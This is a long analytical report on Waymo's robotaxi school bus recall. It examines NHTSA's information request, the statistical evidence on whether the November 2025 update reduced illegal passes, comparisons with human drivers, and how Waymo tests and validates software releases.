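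NHTSA asked for the software version the car was running in each incident, in enough detail to identify individual updates. The agency can then sort the incidents, including the five during the rollout, by whether the car had the remedy. The versions could also show whether violations cluster in the weeks after a particular release, which could mean that the release brought the problem back.

**Encounters.** NHTSA needed the number of encounters with stopped school buses to calculate a failure rate from the violations. But it asked for a single total per car, covering the car's whole time on public roads, which combines encounters under the old and new software. NHTSA also asked when each car began driving on public roads. Cars that started after November 17 would therefore give a figure for the updated software alone, but there would be no earlier figure from the same cars to compare it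 with. To measure the change properly, the agency would need encounters by date or software version.

NHTSA also left "encountered" undefined in this request, though it defined ten or so other terms in the letter. Waymo might count every stopped school bus its sensors detect, including those on the far side of a divided highway, where the car may not have to stop. That would make the failure rate look lower than if Waymo counted only the buses for which the car had to stop.

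**Video and planned paths.** For a post-remedy incident, the footage and the renderings of the software's plans could separate the possible causes:

- If the software recognized the bus and its signals but planned to move out of another vehicle's way, the new ranking did not work.
- If it planned a path around the bus as though around a parked truck, it had failed to recognize the bus or its signals.
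- If it planned to wait until a remote worker's answer arrived, the fault lies in remote assistance.

The agency also asked Waymo to explain the software's decision in each case, and to add renderings of what the software had perceived if the video did not make the decision clear. Waymo would be explaining its own failures, but investigators could check its explanations against the renderings.

**Remote assistance.** NHTSA asked what role remote workers play around school buses, and what criteria they or the software use to decide that a car can proceed. It requested the time of each call for help, all video of the remote worker's involvement, and an explanation of how Waymo changes the screens these workers use. The agency sent these questions 40 days before the East Oltorf Street incident, so it already considered remote assistance a possible cause. The answers would show whether a worker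 who wrongly released a car had broken Waymo's rules or followed them. A worker who broke a good rule may need training, but a bad rule will lead every worker who follows it to make the same mistake.

**Tests and safety measures.** NHTSA asked Waymo to describe every test, simulation and analysis related to the problem, including planned ones, and to hand over the documents, even drafts. It also requested the measures Waymo used to judge safety and their values. The agency could use this information to learn what the phrase "successful validation" in the recall report was based on, and whether Waymo had decided before the release how well the update needed to perform. It could also read the comparative risk study that Waymo's safety committee had begun on October 30.

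**How Waymo learned of each incident.** This request bears on how far to trust the company's figures. A period with few or no violations in Waymo's data would be decent evidence of improvement if its monitoring had found most of the Austin violations before the district wrote about them, but much weaker evidence if the company learned of them mainly from the district's letters.

NHTSA asked Waymo to list every relevant design change since March 4, 2020, with its date, its purpose and the cars that received it, plus any change that might reach the fleet in the next 120 days, through April 2, 2026. The agency could compare the dates of the changes with the dates of violations to see which release, if any, made a difference. It could also learn whether Waymo was already preparing more school bus changes while telling the public that the problem was fixed.

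A large limitation of the letter as a source for the recall query is that NHTSA requested incident counts and related details only up to December 3, 2025. Of the post-remedy incidents with public dates, only the December 1 incident falls within this period. Since NHTSA now says that most of the incidents it knows of happened after November 17, it must have obtained later data, either through further requests or because Waymo volunteered it.

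Much of Waymo's answer may never become public, because a company can ask NHTSA to treat material as confidential and supply a redacted copy for the public file. In a separate investigation, opened after a Waymo struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica in January 2026, NHTSA asked whether the software's approach to school zones varies from place to place. The space for the answer is blank in the public copy of Waymo's reply. In the school bus letter, NHTSA asks nearly the same question about school buses and bus stops.

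### Waymo's response

Waymo told reporters in response to the query that it had made "significant improvements" to how its cars behave around school buses and had "received no citations since March." St-Pierre reports that the company said it would answer NHTSA's questions and that it favored further discussion of how recall procedures should apply to driverless-car software that companies can keep updating.

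The claim about citations does not rule out further illegal passes, because a citation requires someone to record the pass, identify the car and pursue the case. Waymo did not make the much stronger claim that its own monitoring had found no illegal passes since March, though it is in a position to know.

The date also raises doubts about the recall remedy. Waymo finished the remedy in November, told the public in early December that its cars were already better than human drivers in this situation, and kept receiving citations for months. If the cars did improve in the spring, the cause may have been a change made after the November update, such as a later software release or a new rule for remote workers, rather than the remedy described in the recall. Waymo's recall report lists no later change, and the company has not said publicly which improvements it means or when it made them.

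Waymo has a point about procedure. Recall law is written for a single remedy that a company designs, installs and reports as complete, but Waymo changes its software constantly. Filing a new recall for every release that made the cars better around school buses would give NHTSA far more paperwork without making anyone safer. But the agency can't judge a changing remedy unless it knows what changed and when. To get credit for later improvements, Waymo would have to give NHTSA the dates and contents of those releases, and the number of violations and encounters under each.

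## What the violation counts can and cannot show

To judge whether the November update made illegal passes rarer, one needs a rate:

violation rate = violations ÷ encounters

An encounter is one occasion on which a Waymo car meets a stopped school bus with its lights flashing or its stop arm out.

Nearly all the public figures are for violations. School districts count the Waymo cars that passed their buses but not the ones that waited. The only public figure for encounters comes from Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, who wrote in January 2026 that the cars handle "thousands of school bus encounters weekly" across the country, as Blad reported. With a fleet of about 3,000 cars, that is on the order of one encounter per car per week. But "thousands" could mean 2,000 or 9,000, so any rate calculated from it is uncertain by a factor of more than four.

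The number of violations can rise even as the rate per car falls, if the number of cars grows. NHTSA put the fleet at an estimated 2,000 in October 2025, and the June 2026 recall covered almost 4,000, according to ABC13 Houston's *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026). Claims Journal has since carried reports that Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet to 20,000. If Waymo did that and cut its violation rate by three quarters, its cars would still illegally pass 25 percent more school buses than they do now.

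A lower violation count can also mislead when fewer buses are surveyed. Indiana's yearly survey of illegal passes covered 6,408 buses in 2023 but only 3,719 in 2026, so Clinton County Daily News' *Indiana Stop Arm Violations Continue to Pose Serious Safety Threat to Students* warns against concluding from the lower count that the problem has halved.

### How most incidents could follow a fix that helped

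NHTSA's statement that a majority of incidents came after the update sounds like proof that the update failed. But the period after the update is much longer than the period in which the recalled fault was active. Here is an example with assumed numbers:

- **Before the fix:** 13 school weeks, from mid-August to November 17, 2025, with an average of 2,500 cars.
- **After the fix:** 35 school weeks, from November 18, 2025 to November 6, 2026, with an average of 3,500 cars.
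- **Encounters:** one per car per school week throughout.

The fleet would have had 32,500 encounters before the fix and 122,500 after it. Suppose there were 25 violations before the fix, the total that Austin and Atlanta recorded. That is 7.7 violations per 10,000 encounters. If the update halved that rate, one would expect about 47 violations afterward, so 65 percent of all violations would have happened after a fix that worked fairly well.

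Most of the violations in NHTSA's count came after the update, which is evidence that the update did not come close to eliminating illegal passes. In this example, the fleet had 3.8 times as many encounters after the update as before, so the later violations would be a minority only if the rate per encounter had fallen by more than about 73 percent. If the fleet had not grown, the rate would have had to fall by more than 63 percent. The majority is still compatible with a rate that halved, stayed the same or rose.

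How NHTSA collected incidents could bias the comparison in either direction. After October 2025, many more people were looking for Waymo cars near school buses, so they probably caught a larger share of the later passes, which makes the fix look worse than it was. NHTSA also asked Waymo for incidents going back three years. If NHTSA's early count includes passes from before August 2025, the period before the fix was longer than 13 weeks, and the example makes the fix look better than it was.

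### Testing Austin's counts

The comparison is cleaner in Austin, because the school district had the same cameras on all its buses before and after the update, and the dates of the later violations are public. CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* gives a total of 20 in early December, the original 19 plus the pass on December 1. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* dates the next four to December 11, 13 and 19 and January 12. (December 13 was a Saturday, so that date may be wrong.) The pass on January 14 makes 25, and in early March The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that the district had issued 25 tickets to Waymo since August. So there were six violations after the update, and apparently none between January 15 and early March.

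School days are the fairest available measure of time. There were about 63 from August 19 to November 14 and about 63 from November 18 to March 6, excluding Labor Day, Thanksgiving week, two weeks at the turn of the year and Martin Luther King Day. Austin's violation count fell from 19 in the first period to six in the second, or from 1.5 to 0.5 per school week.

Could that be luck? Statisticians usually model rare, separate events with the Poisson distribution, which assumes that events happen independently of each other at a steady average rate. Comparing two such counts takes four steps:

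1. Suppose the update changed nothing, so the rate was the same in both periods.
2. Take the total of 25 violations as given.
3. Each violation was then equally likely to fall in either period, because the periods are equally long. (If they were not, the chance of its falling in the later period would be that period's share of the total time.)
4. Calculate how often chance alone would put six or fewer of the 25 in the later period. This is the same as the chance of getting six or fewer heads in 25 tosses of a fair coin.

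If the violation rate had not changed, the probability of seeing a drop at least this large would be 0.7 percent, or a p-value of 0.007. This comes from a conditional binomial test, which is one-sided here because it checks only for a fall in the rate. Researchers conventionally treat a p-value below 0.05 as reasonable evidence of a real change, but the p-value is not the probability that the fix failed.

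The result depends heavily on which violations and dates one uses:

| Before the fix | After the fix | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 19 violations in 63 school days | 6 in 27 days, to January 14 | 0.34 |
| 19 in 63 days | 6 in 38 days, to January 30 | 0.11 |
| 19 in 63 days | 6 in 63 days, to March 6 | 0.007 |
| 14 in 55 days, leaving out the rollout | 6 in 63 days, to March 6 | 0.03 |
| 12 in 37 days, only those Waymo tied to the recalled fault | 6 in 38 days, to January 30 | 0.11 |

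The top row shows roughly where things stood in mid-January, when the district complained that the violations were continuing. The rate had fallen only from 1.5 to 1.1 per week, and chance could easily produce a drop that small. Stopping the count on the day of a violation also makes the later rate look a bit too high. After seven more weeks without a ticket, the same six violations were fairly strong evidence of improvement.

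The last row is unfair to Waymo because the earlier figure counts only violations with one cause, while the later figure counts violations with any cause. At least one of the six, the January 12 pass, seems to have come from a remote worker's wrong answer. The p-value would be 0.03 if four of the six came from the recalled fault and 0.0002 if none did. Someone with access to Waymo's logs could determine how many did, but a count of tickets doesn't include the cause of each violation.

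In the longest comparison, Austin's violation rate fell by an estimated 68 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 18 to 90 percent. Waymo's spokesperson was therefore probably right to tell FOX 7 Austin in January that the company had seen "material improvement" since the update, and the district was probably also right in saying that cars were still passing its buses.

It is less clear that the November update caused the improvement. All six violations happened in the first 27 school days after the rollout, and none in the next 36. If the rate had been steady since November, the chance of all six falling that early would be about 0.6 percent. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence against a steady rate, because the dividing date was chosen by looking at when the violations stopped. Still, the pattern fits a modest improvement in November and a much larger one in mid-January,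 soon after the East Oltorf Street incident. A later change by Waymo could explain the January drop, or its cars may have met fewer buses.

These p-values are also somewhat too small, because the Poisson model assumes that violations are independent. Violations can cluster, for example when one bad release causes several or when cars keep misjudging the same bus stop. The early period includes about four weeks when most cars did not yet have the faulty release. School days are also only a stand-in for encounters with school buses. If Waymo's traffic in Austin grew over the winter, the rate per encounter fell by more than these figures show. If Waymo routed its cars away from school buses, violations would have fallen even if the software had not improved.

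Austin's data are also too sparse to reliably detect a moderate improvement. If the update had halved the violation rate, 63 more school days would have produced a p-value below 0.05 only about half the time.

### What stop-arm cameras catch

A ticket follows two reviews of the camera footage. Pickford, of the district's police, told FOX 7 Austin that the camera system flags a possible violation and sends the footage to BusPatrol, the company that runs the system. BusPatrol's staff discard clips they think don't show an offense under Texas law. The district's police review the rest and mail a citation to the vehicle's registered owner.

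An illegal pass can go uncounted at any of these steps, and how often that happens is unknown. This matters fairly little for the before-and-after comparison in Austin. If the system missed a third of violations in both periods, both counts would be a third too low and the percentage change would be the same.

Camera coverage matters much more for the country as a whole. The *School Bus Safety Action Plan* (2026) from the Governors Highway Safety Association (GHSA), a group of state road safety offices, reports that American children ride about 500,000 school buses. BusPatrol's stop-arm camera system, the most widely used in the country, covers 40,000 of them, or 8 percent, according to GHSA. The share of buses with any camera is higher because other companies also sell them. But a camera leads to a ticket only where the law allows photo evidence, and several states have authorized that only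 in recent years. States also differ on whether cars must stop for a bus on a four-lane road or one with a median.

The Austin system sends BusPatrol only the passes it detects, so the totals leave out cars that stopped legally. Michael Hout, a psychologist at New Mexico State University who studies illegal passing, argued at a 2026 school transport conference that violation counts need to be paired with data on legal stops, routes and times of day. A district could estimate how often Waymo cars encounter stopped school buses, without relying on Waymo's data, by reviewing the full video from a random sample of bus stops and counting the Waymo cars that waited.

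### No citations since March

Waymo said in November 2026 that it had received no citations since March. How much a count of zero can establish depends on how many buses the cars encountered. If a car has probability *p* of passing a bus illegally at each encounter, the chance of no violations in *n* encounters is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest *p* that would still produce a clean record at least 5 percent of the time is about 3/*n*, a result known as the rule of three. After 300 encounters with no violations, for example, we can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below about 1 in 100, but it could well be 1 in 200.

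The 31 weeks from April 1 to November 6, 2026 included only about 20 school weeks because of the summer holiday. At an assumed 3,000 encounters a week, that is 60,000 encounters, and the upper bound would be 1 in 20,000. This would be an excellent record if every illegal pass led to a citation.

If only 8 percent of the encounters involved a bus with a camera, the citations cover 4,800 encounters and the bound rises to 1 in 1,600. If half the recorded violations never became tickets, the bound rises further, to 1 in 800. In the earlier example, the rate before the fix was about 1 in 1,300, counting only the violations someone had found. Waymo's statement therefore does not rule out that, nationally, its cars commit violations as often as they did before the fix.

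A lack of tickets is much stronger evidence in Austin, because every bus there has cameras. There were about 100 school days between April 1 and November 6, assuming that the new school year began in mid-August like the last one. By the rule of three, having no tickets in that period puts the rate below about three per 100 school days, or 0.15 a week, which is a tenth of the rate before the fix. So if Waymo's statement is accurate, the district is still issuing tickets as before, and Waymo is driving there as much as before, illegal passes in Austin have fallen by at least roughly 90 percent. A few tickets for late October may still have been in the mail when Waymo made the claim, but that would weaken this conclusion only slightly.

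None of the 25 illegal passes ended in a collision, but by the same rule, the chance of a collision on each pass could still be as high as about 12 percent. The true chance is surely far lower, but 25 passes are too few to establish that. NHTSA counted 36 children struck and killed by other vehicles near school buses between 2014 and 2023. Americans illegally pass school buses tens of millions of times a year, so there is very roughly one death for every ten million passes. No robotaxi fleet will produce enough passes to measure a risk that small, so a regulator has to use illegal passes as the measure.

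### Comparing Waymo with human drivers

Waymo also argues that people do worse. Peña wrote in January that the company was confident its performance around school buses was "superior to human drivers."

Human drivers often pass school buses illegally, so they are a low standard for judging driverless cars. The National Association of State Directors of Pupil Transportation Services (NASDPTS) asks school bus drivers to count illegal passes on a single day each year. In the 2025–26 school year, 101,334 bus drivers in 39 states and the District of Columbia, about a quarter of the country's total, counted 56,024 illegal passes, according to School Transportation News' *Illegal School Bus Passing Numbers Indicate Decrease, 'Still Too Many'*. From this count, NASDPTS estimated about 213,800 passes a day nationwide and 38.4 million over a 180-day school year, compared with 39.3 million the year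 before and 45.2 million the year before that.

The survey is voluntary, and drivers have to count passing cars while watching children, so the national total is a rough estimate. The estimate also assumes that the three quarters of drivers who did not take part see as many passes as those who did. Florida, California, Georgia and Texas accounted for about 60 percent of the reported incidents, but participation varied by state.

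The survey also measures passes per bus, which is a larger obstacle to the comparison. It found a little over one pass per day for every two buses, and converting this to a rate per encounter requires knowing how many cars stopped. If a bus meets 50 cars a day that must stop for it, about 1 in 90 passes illegally. If it meets 200, about 1 in 360 does. Both rates are worse than the 1 in 1,300 for Waymo in the earlier example. But the bus drivers in the survey were trying to count every pass, whereas Waymo's figure leaves out passes that nobody reported. If cameras and witnesses caught only 8 percent of Waymo's violations, its true rate would have been about 1 in 100, which is within the range of the human figures. Waymo's claim is plausible, and its own logs may well support it, but nobody can confirm it from the public numbers.

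Austin again allows a better comparison, since the same cameras and reviewers cover both Waymo's cars and human drivers. Of the roughly 6,700 citations the district had mailed by about the end of November 2025, 19 or 20 went to Waymo, or about 1 in 350. Waymo's cars were already doing better than the average driver before the fix if they made up more than 1 in 350 of the vehicles that met a stopped school bus in Austin, and worse if they made up less. Waymo could estimate this share from its own records, and publishing it would support its case better than a national comparison.

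The January 12 incident gives Waymo's argument some support, since five of the six vehicles that passed the bus had human drivers. Waymo also told FOX 7 Austin that its cars have 12 times fewer crashes involving injuries to pedestrians than human benchmarks. That figure covers all of Waymo's driving, while the recall concerns one uncommon situation, so the cars could be much safer than human drivers overall and still handle school buses badly.

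### One driver or thousands

Pickford accepts that Waymo's 24 violations look like "a small drop in the bucket" compared with the district's 7,000. But he says about 98 percent of people ticketed in the first semester did not get a second ticket, while Waymo kept committing violations. "The Waymos were not learning," he told The Texas Tribune. He added that the company knew what its cars were doing, because it paid every ticket on time.

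The 98 percent figure is weaker evidence of learning than it sounds. If tickets changed nobody's behavior and each driver who regularly met school buses received one ticket every 25 semesters on average, about 98 percent of those ticketed in any one semester would still not get a second that semester, because tickets are rare. To show that drivers learn, the district would have to compare how often they illegally pass buses before and after a ticket. Judging Waymo's update requires the same kind of comparison.

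The district's other evidence that tickets work is a reported drop in repeat offenders and in total violations, though total violations may not have fallen. Hafezizadeh, its transportation director, reported both drops to School Transportation News, saying violations had gone from between 10,000 and 12,000 a year to a little over 7,000 since BusPatrol's cameras arrived. But the district had already mailed more than 7,000 citations between August and mid-January. If Hafezizadeh meant that total, the comparison is between half a school year and a full one.

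Pickford's comparison also treats the whole fleet as one driver, which is unfair to Waymo as a measure of risk. Its cars were driving about two million miles a week in 2025, as much as 8,000 people who each drive 250 miles a week. Even an excellent driver would get many tickets over that distance. To judge how dangerous the next Waymo car is, a parent needs the rate of violations per school bus encounter, not the fleet's total number of tickets.

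Counting each car as a separate driver would be just as misleading in the other direction. Waymo's 25 Austin tickets were presumably spread over many cars, so most of those cars may have received only one, and Waymo could then meet or nearly meet Pickford's 98 percent standard. That would not show that the cars' driving had improved, because they all run the same software, and a car that has never had a ticket is as likely to illegally pass a school bus as one that has.

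Pickford's view of the fleet as one driver is better for judging a recall. Ticketing one human driver doesn't correct the others, but Waymo can use a single violation to correct every car it owns, and it told NHTSA in December 2025 that it had done so. It is reasonable to expect the whole fleet to improve at once after such a correction. Waymo can fairly ask for that improvement to be measured per encounter, but it can't use the fleet's size to explain why the same mistake continued after the fix.

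## How Waymo tests a fix before and after release

It took months of road data to get even a rough idea of whether the school bus update had worked. Waymo didn't have that data when it decided whether to release the update, so it relied on tests. The company has described its testing in papers and posts since 2020, but none of them covers the school bus fix.

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives the usual route from a problem on the road to a new release:

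1. A program called the Critic searches recordings of the fleet's driving and flags behavior that could have been better.
2. Waymo generates better alternatives to what the car did and trains the driving software on them.
3. The retrained software drives in a simulator, and the Critic checks whether the problem has gone.
4. Waymo releases the software only if its safety review finds no unreasonable risk.

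The school bus fix may not have followed this route exactly. Waymo told NHTSA that its engineers "developed software changes" in October 2025, which could mean they retrained a model, rewrote a rule by hand, or both.

### Finding the problem

According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), the Critic checks the millions of miles the fleet drives each week for traffic violations and smaller faults such as uncomfortable braking.

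The Critic can miss a violation if it makes the same mistake as the car. Waymo builds the driving software, the simulator and the Critic from one foundation model, a large neural network trained to understand driving in general. If that model tends to miss a bus's flashing lights at dusk, the car may drive past the bus and the Critic may not flag it. Waymo acknowledges that without a discerning Critic, the driving software risks "grading its own homework." Austin's stop-arm cameras don't have this weakness because they don't use Waymo's model.

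### Replaying and varying recorded drives

The simplest test of a fix is to replay a known violation. Engineers feed the new software the sensor data from the original drive and check whether the car would now wait. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) lists large-scale log playback as one way the company measures performance before release.

Replay is good for confirming that a fix changes the decision that caused a known incident, but it shows little of what happens next. Suppose a recording shows a car that waited five seconds for a school bus and then drove on. If the new software keeps waiting, the recording is no use after the fifth second because it shows the view from a moving car, so the test can't show whether the software would have waited until the stop arm folded in. Other road users also repeat their recorded movements whatever the car does,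 which is why Waymo calls replay on its own "insufficient".

In a closed-loop simulation, the simulated world responds to the car. Engineers can keep the bus stopped for as long as they choose, and a driver behind can lose patience and pull around. The result depends on how realistic the simulated bus and drivers are. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) cautions that a simulation of what would have happened depends on its model and may not be definitive.

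Engineers can also invent variations on a real event. In February 2026, Waymo introduced the Waymo World Model, which generates artificial camera images and readings from lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light (Waymo, 2026). With it, engineers can change the road layout, traffic signals, weather, time of day and behavior of other road users. They could turn one Austin violation into hundreds of tests, with the bus in the rain, on a wider street, or half hidden behind a truck. Waymo announced the model three months after the school bus update, so its engineers may not have had it when they tested the fix.

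Waymo notes that longer simulations are harder to compute and to keep realistic, though it has a more efficient version for long scenes. A school bus can stand with its lights flashing for a minute, and the recalled fault appeared while cars were waiting, so a simulation that stopped after ten seconds could miss it.

Simulations also leave out whatever their designers didn't think to include. A simulation in which remote assistance always gives the right answer would never reproduce the East Oltorf Street incident of January 12. Waymo runs tens of billions of miles in simulation, but that total is weak evidence of how its cars behave around school buses unless the simulations include many of them.

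### Closed courses and the Austin buses

On a closed course, Waymo can test real sensors on real objects without endangering the public. These tests can expose errors that a simulator would miss, for example if its generated images make flashing lights easier to see than they really are. But a closed course lacks ordinary traffic and allows far fewer repetitions than a simulator.

In December 2025, Waymo collected data on at least seven of the Austin school district's buses in a parking lot. Its cars recorded the buses' lights from varying distances, both the red ones and the amber ones that warn that a bus is about to stop. Waymo had finished installing the recall remedy on every car a month earlier, so the session can't have been part of that remedy's validation. The remedy changed what a car does once it has recognized a bus with active signals, while pictures of lights at different distances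 help it recognize the signals. Waymo was apparently still working on recognition.

Missy Cummings, a robotics researcher at George Mason University and a former NHTSA adviser, objected to the use of parking-lot data. On a street, other vehicles can hide the bus, the sun may be behind it, and the car has to detect it while handling everything else. Software that recognizes the lights perfectly in an empty lot may therefore miss them in traffic. The data could still help Waymo determine how far away its sensors can detect the lights.

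Koopman argues that Waymo has to teach its software an exception. At an ordinary stop sign, a car stops and then goes when the way is clear, but at a school bus's stop arm it must stay stopped even if the road is empty. The software won't learn that difference from more pictures of the lights unless its training also covers what the car should do and for how long.

Waymo cars were still passing Austin's buses in mid-January. That doesn't prove the data were useless, since Waymo would have needed time to train on them and release the result.

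### Approving a release

*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025), written by Waymo staff, is the company's most detailed account of how it approves software. It lists twelve criteria for a release. The expert in charge of each testing method reports on the results, a steering committee of senior leaders makes a recommendation, and the Safety Board decides. Waymo sets the targets before the review begins, which makes it harder to excuse a bad result afterward.

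The most relevant criterion for school buses is compliance with the rules of the road. Waymo translates traffic laws into testable requirements, and the software must reach a minimum score on groups of scenarios. For the rules it prioritizes, Waymo also compares the software's predicted performance with a target, such as a success rate per encounter. The public figures don't include this kind of rate. The paper gives no numerical targets and doesn't list the priority rules, so it is not public whether stopping for school buses was one of them in 2025.

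Several of the other criteria would reveal little about this fault. One compares the car with a model of an attentive human driver at avoiding collisions that other road users start. Waymo (2026) has since introduced ReD, a more elaborate model of how a careful and competent driver behaves. A car can score well on avoiding collisions and still pass school buses illegally, because nearly all such passes end without a crash.

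Waymo also sets targets for how much its cars delay other vehicles. These could work against the fix, because a car that waits longer for school buses may do worse on them. The recalled fault came from a feature meant to reduce such delays. The steering committee can weigh results on different criteria against each other, which no single test can do, but it can only consider what the tests measured. Everyone involved in the approval works for Waymo, as does the separate team that checks the reasoning behind the process.

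Favarò and colleagues write that a single failing indicator seldom decides whether a release is too risky, although single events have blocked releases. This approach is sensible for judging a car's driving as a whole, but it is a poor way to approve a recall remedy, which should have to pass the test for the defect it is meant to fix.

Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) states that the company applies the same analysis to safety-relevant updates as it did when it first judged the cars ready for the road. It is unclear whether the urgent school bus hotfix went through the full analysis. Installation began six days after the Field Safety Committee's decision, and the recall chronology does not mention the Safety Board until two weeks after the rollout ended.

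### Releasing it in stages

Waymo follows a rollout plan for each release. According to Favarò and colleagues, it can limit how many miles the fleet drives on new software and divide those miles among cities based on how well it understands each one. During the first stages, Waymo monitors the cars more closely to check whether they are performing as expected from testing. If a serious problem appears at any time, it can suspend all or part of the service.

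A staged release is much better at catching faults that show up every day, such as cars stopping for no reason, than at catching rare ones. Suppose Waymo installs an update on 300 cars and watches them for three school days. If each car meets one stopped school bus a week, that gives about 180 encounters. If the update did nothing and cars still passed 1 in 1,300 buses illegally, there would be an 87 percent chance of seeing no violations. Monitoring for rare faults therefore has to continue long after the last car has the update.

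### What the recall filing discloses

In the recall report NHTSA published, Waymo gave no test cases, pass criteria or results to support its claim of "successful validation." A reader can't tell whether Waymo replayed the 12 school bus passes that led to citations, tested on a closed course, or checked that cars still made way for city buses and ambulances.

Without the criteria for passing the test, "successful" could mean very different things. The software may have waited correctly in every replay, which would show that the fix worked on the known incidents. Or its predicted rate of illegal passes may have fallen below some target, in which case Waymo expected some to continue and the later violations would be much less surprising.

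A useful disclosure could be a single paragraph giving the number of school bus scenarios, the required score, and the scores of the old and new software. The old software's score is essential because a test that the faulty version also passes can't show that the fault has been fixed.

### Regression and later releases

Every car had the remedy on November 17, 2025, but that is weak evidence about how the fleet drives a year later. Waymo validated the remedy as part of one release, and any of the releases the fleet has received since could cause another regression like the one in August 2025.

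To protect the fix, Waymo would have to repeat at least these tests with each release:

- **Known violations:** replays of every recorded pass, followed by closed-loop versions in which the car has to wait until the bus has finished.
- **Other school bus scenarios:** different streets, lighting, distances and waiting times, with the same minimum score as before.
- **Related behavior:** encounters with city buses and emergency vehicles, because a car that has become better at waiting may have become worse at making way.
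- **Remote assistance:** the questions that cars send to remote workers, and what the cars do after a wrong answer.

Waymo compares releases with each other. Favarò and colleagues describe checking whether predicted collisions have become more frequent than in earlier versions, and tracing differences to particular engineering changes. They also describe frequently updated measures that show whether a change has moved performance in the intended direction. A rare behavior can get much worse without visibly affecting such averages, so the car's behavior around school buses needs its own tests.

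Outside guidance also recommends reassessing a vehicle when it is updated. According to *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025), the international technical specification for automated driving safety, ISO/TS 5083:2025, says a developer should assess how a field update affects safety, performance and legal compliance, then revise the safety case, the structured argument that the vehicle is safe enough. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) calls for monitoring to give early warning when an updated car responds differently from the one that passed the original assessment. A European research project is due to develop a method for this by 2028.

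Side effects are harder to predict when software has learned its behavior from data. In conventional software, an engineer can usually trace which functions use a changed line of code and test those. A neural network stores what it has learned in millions or billions of numbers, and most of them affect many behaviors at once. Training it to handle roadworks also changes some of the numbers it uses to recognize a school bus. Engineers can't confirm that the school bus behavior is unchanged by inspecting the network, so they have to test it again.

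Waymo has been replacing specialized modules with fewer, larger models. A larger model can learn from more data, and engineers have fewer separate parts to maintain, but one round of retraining can affect more of the car's driving. Waymo also trains large "teacher" models and compresses them into smaller "student" models that can run in a car. A student could lose a rarely used skill that its teacher had, so the tests have to cover the student.

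A hand-written rule wouldn't change during retraining, but it would still depend on the output of the learned parts. If the November fix is such a rule, it wouldn't work with a later model that fails to recognize a bus's signals.

Waymo's cars have a separate safeguard program that could help. It checks each path that the main software proposes against physical limits and traffic laws, and can reject it. But it seems to rely on the same model's description of the objects around the car. If so, neither program would detect a bus that the model missed. Waymo also has not explained why the safeguard didn't prevent the recalled fault, since those cars had recognized the bus and were already yielding to it. Perhaps the safeguard didn't yet include the school bus law, or perhaps it made an exception for cars that were clearing the way.

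### How much confidence carries over

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) holds that test evidence for a reliability claim must come from the same version of the software. It says that carrying data over from earlier versions is probably infeasible for learned components, because nobody can explain how the versions differ. If every release needed a new safety record, a fleet with frequent updates would never build one up. Waymo is less strict. When it reviews a release, it combines tests of the new version with road data from earlier versions that it still considers relevant, but it has not published a formula for how much the older data should count.

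Researchers have tried to derive such a formula with conservative Bayesian inference. In ordinary Bayesian inference, an assessor starts with beliefs about how likely each possible failure rate is and updates them as evidence comes in. People can rarely justify such detailed beliefs. In the conservative version, the assessor states only one or two beliefs they can defend, then calculates the most pessimistic conclusion consistent with them.

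*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) applies this to staged rollouts. If an assessor is 90 percent confident that a car's software has no dangerous faults, and the fleet then drives some distance without a mishap, the assessor can be at least 94 percent confident that the fleet will drive another five times that distance without one. A steadily growing fleet will cover that extra distance sooner, so the same confidence covers a future period only about 1.45 times as long as the fleet has already been driving.

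Most of that 94 percent comes from the assessor's original 90 percent. A single mishap also eliminates that confidence, so the method can't be used for Waymo's record with school buses. And it holds only while the software stays the same. Bishop and colleagues warn that repairs to a learned system might make its failure rate go up and down without clear improvement.

Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, deal directly with a new version that its developers believe is better. If the old version's failure rate is known to be *p*, and the assessor's confidence that the new version is no worse is *c*, then before any tests of the new version:

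worst-case expected failure rate = 1 − (1 − *p*) × *c*

Suppose the old software illegally passed 1 in 1,000 school buses, and Waymo was 90 percent confident that the new software was no worse. The worst-case expected rate would be 1 − 0.999 × 0.9, or about 10 percent, which is 100 times the old rate. There is a 10 percent chance that the new software is worse, and because the assessor has given no limit on how much worse, the calculation has to allow for the software illegally passing every bus it meets.

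A little direct testing removes most of this pessimism. If the new software handled 100 realistic encounters without a failure, the same reasoning would give a worst-case expected failure rate of about 0.14 percent, and after 1,000 it would give about 0.104 percent. But the worst-case rate would never fall below the old rate of 0.1 percent, however many tests the software passed, because the assessor claimed only that the new version was no worse. A recall remedy has to be better than the old software, so this kind of argument can't show that it worked.

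Littlewood and colleagues show that if an assessor applies the beliefs that were justified for the old version to the new one, then updates them with clean test results, the conclusion can be too optimistic, even if the assessor is certain that the new version is better. One reason is that a terrible version would almost certainly fail a test, while a mediocre one might pass. If an update turns terrible software into mediocre software, a clean test result is therefore less reassuring than the old beliefs would imply.

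*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) estimates how much evidence from earlier conditions adds to a safety assessment in new ones. In its example, a car has driven through a winter and must now be judged for the summer. The assessor is 90 percent confident that summer is no more dangerous, and the car has handled 200 summer scenarios without a failure. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises the assessor's confidence that the car fails less than once in 1,000 scenarios from 84.4 to 89.9 percent. About 120 additional summer scenarios would have the same effect. Beyond a certain point, more winter scenarios add almost nothing.

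The software in that example stays the same, and the researchers leave updates to future work. Updates are likely to be harder to assess. An assessor can count rainy days and dark hours to support the claim that summer is no worse, but has no comparable statistics on how retraining has changed a neural network.

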